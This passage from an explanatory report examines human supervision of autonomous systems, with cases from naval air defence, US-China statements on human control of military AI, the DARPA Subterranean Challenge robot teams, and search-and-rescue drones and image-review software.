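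A more recent accident shows that poor information can mislead a crew without any obvious fault in the automation. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed within one or two aircraft lengths of the second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy's findings that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening and the identification system had been failing for weeks, but the crew assumed that both were working. They also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. The officer who could have ordered the ship to cease fire did not do so until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

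### The dispute over supervised weapons

Supporters of supervised autonomy argue that a person who can stop a weapon is a workable safeguard, and that requiring approval for every shot would sometimes leave people undefended. Hawley accepts much of this. He writes that operators who try to control each interception could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He warns against trusting the automation too little as well as too much. Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports this position.

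A supervisor can also limit the damage after a first mistake. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Before an attack, commanders can exercise control by choosing when to use automatic mode and which kinds of target to allow.

The best mode depends on how many of the apparent missiles are real. Suppose that a pause to check each target would catch every mistaken classification but let one real missile in ten get through. If 98 of 100 apparent missiles are real, the pause saves two aircraft and lets in about ten missiles. If only 60 are real, it saves 40 aircraft and lets in six missiles. Commanders can choose the mode hours or days ahead, when they have time to think and can ask others what is flying.

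Critics argue that under time pressure, supervision becomes nominal. Some of the best evidence for this view also comes from Hawley. He writes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. US air-defence systems had long been required to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience officials could consider "a warm body" at the controls sufficient. A general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley now doubts that any training is adequate, because people are bad at staying vigilant for rare events.

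*Meaning-less Human Control* extends the criticism to air defence in general. It argues that operators have lost much of their meaningful control over individual targets as militaries have automated air-defence systems, and that governments have come to accept this as normal. Its cases include the Patriot shootdowns and three airliners that air-defence crews shot down.

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. More human control would not have corrected that mistake, which complicates the argument for restricting automation. Critics can reply that the crew's failure is further evidence that people cannot exercise good judgment in a few minutes of danger, but that is as much a reason to improve automation as to restrict it.

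Supporters and critics of supervision are partly discussing different decisions. The case for supervision is strongest where people set the mode and limits in advance, while the critics are most convincing about the veto over a single shot. A veto is worth having if the operator has evidence that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither, but their presence would have met the requirements of a policy that asks only for an operator to be present.

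### What governments have said about human control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. That wording identifies the decision but does not specify how much time or information the person making it must have.

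The understanding that President Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and vaguer. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it, in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI:

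- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Each version of the rule would allow different things. A rule about any military decision would cover every shot a Patriot battery fires. A rule about major actions might cover none of those shots, unless one hit an airliner. A rule about launching major operations could let a general approve an air campaign and leave every attack in it to software.

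All three also depend on what counts as human involvement. A person could approve each shot, hold a veto, choose the target before jamming cuts the link, or switch on the automatic mode and leave it unattended. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included it.

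The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control at the White House in September. He asked again in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. If a weapon fired by mistake, such a channel might help the government responsible explain the mistake before the other retaliated, provided that it knew what its weapon had done.

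China and the United States also define autonomous weapons differently. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count only weapons that have no human oversight and can't be shut off once in operation. This lets China support a ban that would leave out nearly every system a military might want to build. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would not meet this definition, because its crew can stop it, but the Pentagon's 2023 definition would count it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Neither definition sets a minimum time for the crew to decide or requires that they have any evidence besides the machine's own classification.

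## Search and rescue robots and drones

A robot searching a mine or a collapsed building may be only a few hundred metres from its supervisor, so signal delay hardly matters. But rock and concrete block radio, so the supervisor can lose contact with the robot just because it turns a corner. Often nobody has a map of what lies ahead.

### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an $82 million competition, tested how well teams of robots could search under these conditions. Early rounds took place in a mine in 2019 and an unfinished nuclear power station in 2020. The final, in September 2021, combined tunnels, caves and a mock underground station in a cavern in Kentucky. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, describe the rules of the final:

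- Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins that stood for survivors.
- A report scored a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its true position.
- A team could submit only 45 reports.
- Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course.

One person could not steer several robots at once, and the radio link was unreliable, so the robots had to explore without waiting for approval, with the supervisor on the loop. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports, which gave them a reason to put the same person in the loop for reporting, to check each find before submission.

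CERBERUS, an international team of universities and companies, tied with a team led by CSIRO at 23 points and won because it had scored its last point earlier. MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, came third with 18 points, and the two lowest-scoring teams got two each.

### Beyond radio range

Some robots dropped small radio relays behind them to extend the network. CERBERUS also let its robots leave the network for a limited time. The supervisor gave a robot between 5 and 13 minutes to explore and the same amount of time to return. When it returned, it sent its map and reported what it had found, and the supervisor chose where it should go next.

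With a 13-minute budget, a robot could be away for 26 minutes. If it found a survivor in the first minute, the supervisor might not learn of it for another 25 minutes, and never would if the robot broke down before returning. Shorter trips reduce both risks, but the robot cannot go as far and the supervisor has to give it new instructions more often. Tranzatto and his team believe their short trips helped, though they did not compare them with longer ones.

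Two CERBERUS robots each got stuck at an obstacle that had not been there before, and the supervisor could help only the one within radio range. That robot had been retracing its path home. The other had been heading for a new area to explore, and began to retrace its path only after trying for some time to get through. In both cases, only the supervisor could cancel the retracing. He cancelled it for the first robot and sent it to explore elsewhere. The second stayed stuck for the rest of the run, and he did not realise that it was still working. The design relied on a human command to end the retracing, even where no command could reach the robot. A time limit would at least have let the robot try something else.

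*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush et al., 2023) reports that the detection software on MARBLE's robots often missed objects that the cameras had captured. The supervisor found five of these objects by eye where the link was good enough for live or stored video. Three others were out of radio range, where only the software could have found them, and it missed them.

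That video let the supervisor see more than the detection software selected. MARBLE had not planned to send it, but added it with a simple change of settings. Of the 11 visible objects the team scored, the software reported six and the supervisor found the other five in the video.

### What the supervisors did

MARBLE's supervisor intervened five times during the final, each time by driving a robot by hand.

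| Purpose | Time spent driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave passage | 4 minutes | Reached a small cavern, two points |
| Get through fog in a tunnel | 10 minutes | Reached several new areas, six points |
| Keep a robot from leaving the course | 24 seconds | A precaution, no points |
| Go down stairs beside a station platform | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Failed |
| Keep another robot from leaving the course | 21 seconds | A precaution, no points |

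(One table in the paper swaps the scores for the first two, but the text repeatedly gives six for the fog.)

The robot's software could not plan a path through the fog, but the supervisor could see enough in the low-resolution video to steer. Once through, the robot went back to exploring by itself. It also needed help on the stairs, but the attempt to steer it there failed because the link kept dropping out. Unlike autonomous exploration, steering by video requires a steady link.

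The supervisor's five interventions took 18 of the 60 minutes, and two of them led to eight of the team's 18 points. Those eight points may overstate the supervisor's contribution, since another robot might have reached some of the objects later. The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot only because the others were exploring unaided. The supervisor still missed three objects that the robots had sent information about, which Biggie and colleagues attribute to a heavy workload.

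CERBERUS's supervisor was overloaded by gas reports, a more avoidable problem. The team had set its gas detectors to report carbon dioxide at 1,500 parts per million, half the level in DARPA's specification, so that the robots would detect a leak from further away. Between the 10th and 15th minutes, one robot sent 30 gas reports. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes. He also had little time to decide where to drop radio relays, and the team used only three of its eight.

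In an earlier round, a supervisor came to rely less on a faulty robot. *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022) describes a run at the power station in which a software fault repeatedly sent a walking robot home when it should have been exploring. The supervisor began to steer it more after about 38 minutes, and after 54 minutes he switched off its autonomous exploration and chose every waypoint himself. The fault may not have got worse, but each needless trip home would have wasted more time as the robot got further from the entrance.

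He could do this when the robot's software proved unreliable because the link still worked, helped by two relays that the robot had dropped. In the same run, a second walking robot got stuck on an obstacle where there was no signal, so he could not help it and had to rely on its software.

In the 2019 round, CERBERUS scored only five points. Four of them came from a rover that the supervisor drove by joystick over a fibre-optic cable after both walking robots had failed to get further. In one run, the supervisor set the wrong boundaries for a drone, which kept it out of an area no other robot had explored. The team concluded that operator error accounted for a significant share of its mistakes in the first two rounds, and blamed the errors on pressure, too many computers and too little practice.

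### Human-robot teams and full autonomy

None of these runs shows how the robots would have done without a supervisor. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) investigated this with the CSIRO team's robots in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Four of the paper's 16 missions were reanalysed hour-long runs from earlier tests in Queensland caves. Operators had driven robots by hand for less than nine minutes of those four hours, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

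The comparison consisted of 12 half-hour missions at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. The researchers laid out three courses with ramps, stairs, loose ground and narrow gaps, and hid 16 objects in each. Two expert operators each ran every course twice. In the first run, the operator could direct or drive the robots at any time. In the second, the robots explored alone. Most missions used three robots, and one pair of missions used four.

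"Full autonomy" applied only to exploration. The detection software raised so many false alarms that an operator still had to confirm each find, though the operator could not correct a wrong label or position. Safety staff carrying emergency stops also followed every robot.

| Course and operator | Objects found when the operator could intervene | Objects found when the robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
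| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81. The extra two are probably objects that the robots found on Course 2 but the operator confirmed only after time ran out.

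Seven of the 11 extra objects found with an operator's help came from one pair of missions, in which the robots did very badly when they explored alone. The researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. One robot got through, but its software gave it nothing to do on the other side, so a large part of the course went unsearched. The operator who was watching thought a couple of waypoints would probably have solved the problem. In the other operator's pair of missions on the same course, the robots exploring alone found 14 objects, as many as the human-robot team.

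When operators could intervene, the robots covered about 11% more ground and had two safety incidents instead of three, though that difference in incidents is too small to mean much. Operators drove robots by hand for an average of only two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy, a mode in which the operator marks areas or tasks as important and the robots work out which robot goes where and how. Operators mostly intervened to save time, get robots through tight gaps and send them to places the robots had missed.

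Directing the robots took attention away from their reports. Operators who could intervene took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots explored alone. Confirming it took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. In one mission a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the picture until more than ten minutes later. The researchers had not asked operators to be quick, and operators had already seen each course before the robots explored it alone, which would have helped them to recognise objects. Still, a rescue service should probably give the job of checking possible survivors to someone who is not also directing robots.

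Both operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, but watching the robots work alone raised their opinion of them. One concluded that operators should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. He recalled a cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over and caused rollovers that damaged the hardware. Another operator admitted that one day he had wanted to intervene more partly because he was in a bad mood.

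The operators became more willing to rely on the robots because they had seen them succeed, even though the distance had not changed. They may have come to rely on them slightly too much, since the robots exploring alone found at least three fewer objects in two of the six pairs. With only two operators and six pairs, the experiment cannot show how often such failures happen. The researchers had also placed radio relays around the course, which gave the operators a better link than they could expect in a real disaster. With a worse link, they might have been unable to salvage the bad run on Course 2.

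### What a rescue drone should tell its supervisor

Drones above a river have an easier radio path than robots underground, but their supervisors still have to choose which decisions to hand over. DroneResponse, a project led from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, worked on this question with local firefighters and other emergency services. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a search for someone in a river. Several drones scan the water with cameras. When one detects a person with enough confidence, it starts tracking them and alerts its supervisor, who looks at the picture and confirms the find. The incident commander then sends a boat.

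The supervisor can change the drone's permissions so that it needs her approval before tracking, which moves her from on the loop to in the loop for that decision. Letting the drone track first usually makes sense, because it may lose sight of a drowning person while waiting for approval, and following a floating log for a minute wastes little.

Other decisions depend on information that only people have. A drone might calculate that a second drone could bring a flotation device before the boat arrives. But the supervisor may know that the boat is closer than the drone estimated, or may see that the victim is unconscious and could not hold on to the device. Firefighters also know where fallen trees and roots tend to trap people, and can tell the drones to search those places more slowly and at a lower altitude.

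Most drones fly home when their batteries run low. The project's discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard led to an exception. If a drone had found someone and no other drone or rescuer was near, it would stay until its battery ran out, then land on the water and act as a beacon. A person could still order it home. The drone needs the rule in advance because it might be out of contact with its operator when its battery runs low.

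Agrawal and colleagues think that a drone should report its position, altitude and battery level, and be able to explain each decision by giving the information and reasons behind it. They suggest that supervisors give a drone more authority when it has been identifying objects accurately, and less in weather that its vision software hasn't been suitably trained for. This would match reliance to a particular ability under particular conditions, which Lee and See call specificity. The suggestions came from design work with emergency services, so they reflect what responders and engineers considered useful but don't show whether it improves rescues.

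Explanations can also overload a supervisor. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which drones explained their actions. For example, a drone might report that it had detected mist and was flying lower and more slowly to see better. When several drones reported events at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

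The researchers then put the relevant video frames inside each explanation, so a supervisor could check a claim without searching the screen. They displayed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low. Otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting by itself. Their guidelines recommend leaving out operational details, using icons instead of text where possible, and giving priority to behaviour that could endanger the mission.

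Hiding explanations when confidence is high saves the supervisor's attention, but it can also hide mistakes that the software rates with high confidence. In one of the project's recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If the software had rated this detection with high confidence, the supervisor would have seen only the coloured border and would have had to notice the mistake in the video. A safer rule would also depend on what the decision commits the team to. A drone that leaves its search area to follow something should show the supervisor the image behind that decision, regardless of the confidence level.

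### What rescue teams use

Real rescue flights have involved much less autonomy than these designs. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) examined 114 incidents between 2016 and 2021 in which a rescue team in Boulder County, Colorado, flew drones. The drones could follow waypoints or fly back and forth over an area in parallel lines, but the pilots rarely used these functions during searches.

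One reason was that the functions took a long time to set up. They also treated all ground alike, but a missing person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than lying in the field beside it. To search the ditch, a pilot may need to fly slowly along it and look in from several angles. In the mountains, the drones could not adjust their height well enough as the ground rose and fell. The team did often use automatic flight to photograph accident and crime scenes, where it wanted complete, even coverage and nothing was moving.

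These pilots stayed in control at distances from a few hundred feet to several miles. This is some evidence that remote operators don't have to rely on automation, though the drones usually had a good link and could hover while the pilot thought. Flying low over rough ground while studying the video is difficult, so the pilots often relied on a second person to watch the screen. Ray and colleagues want better automation so that each drone needs fewer people, but they found the existing functions inadequate for situations that keep changing.

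American aviation rules have kept most pilots close to their drones. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, people would mostly monitor highly automated aircraft instead of flying them by hand. Many police and fire departments already send drones from rooftop docks to emergency calls, with a pilot in a control room.

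Rescuers have been more willing to automate the review of photographs after a flight. In July 2025, Italy's mountain rescue service used software to find the body of a climber who had disappeared ten months earlier on Monviso, in the Alps. Rescuers chose which gullies to search, and two drones took about 2,600 photographs of them in five hours. The software flagged places to examine more closely, and a red patch in one of them turned out to be the climber's helmet.

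A person would need more than seven hours to look through 2,600 photographs at ten seconds each. The software can therefore save a lot of time, and in this case people made the decisions before and after it ran. But one success gives little information about how often the software misses someone.

### Missed survivors and wasted searches

Image-flagging software can miss a person or flag something that is not one. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. A miss harms the missing person. A false alarm can send rescuers on a dangerous climb to a red rock, and it can also harm the missing person if the climb takes the only available team away from the right valley.

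Rescuers have limited time to check what the software flags, so the most sensitive setting may not be the best choice, even though a life matters more than a wasted climb. Suppose one of 2,600 photographs shows the missing person. On a sensitive setting, the software has a 95% chance of flagging that photograph, and flags 520 altogether. On a strict setting, it has an 80% chance and flags 130. A rescuer who takes ten seconds over each can check 360 in an hour, which is enough for all 130 but not all 520.

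With the strict setting, she finishes in 22 minutes and has an 80% chance of finding the person. With the sensitive setting, she reviews only 69% of the flagged photographs in the hour, so her chance is 66% if they are in random order. She would need 87 minutes to review them all and raise her chance to 95%. CERBERUS's supervisor had this problem when his 30 gas reports kept him from dealing with better reports.

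The software can avoid most of this conflict by showing the most suspicious photographs first. She would then have roughly an 80% chance after 22 minutes, and could continue towards 95% if she had time.

The search coordinator also has to interpret the result when the software flags nothing. Suppose a hiker is equally likely to be in a forest or in an open valley. A drone photographs both, and the software finds nobody. If the software would detect a person 80% of the time in either place, the two remain equally likely. But if trees reduce its detection rate in the forest to 30%, the probability that the hiker is in the forest and was missed is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, compared with 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, for the valley. The hiker therefore has a 78% chance (0.35 / 0.45) of being in the forest. A coordinator who assumed that the software worked equally well everywhere might send half her teams to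 the valley.

Rescuers find out when the software raises a false alarm but seldom when it misses someone, as with the operator whose search robot chose which rooms to show her. A service that adjusts the software in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, and will probably make the software too strict about what it flags. The service can measure how often the software misses people by hiding mannequins or volunteers in forests, gullies and open ground, flying a drone over them, and counting how many the software flags in each type of terrain.
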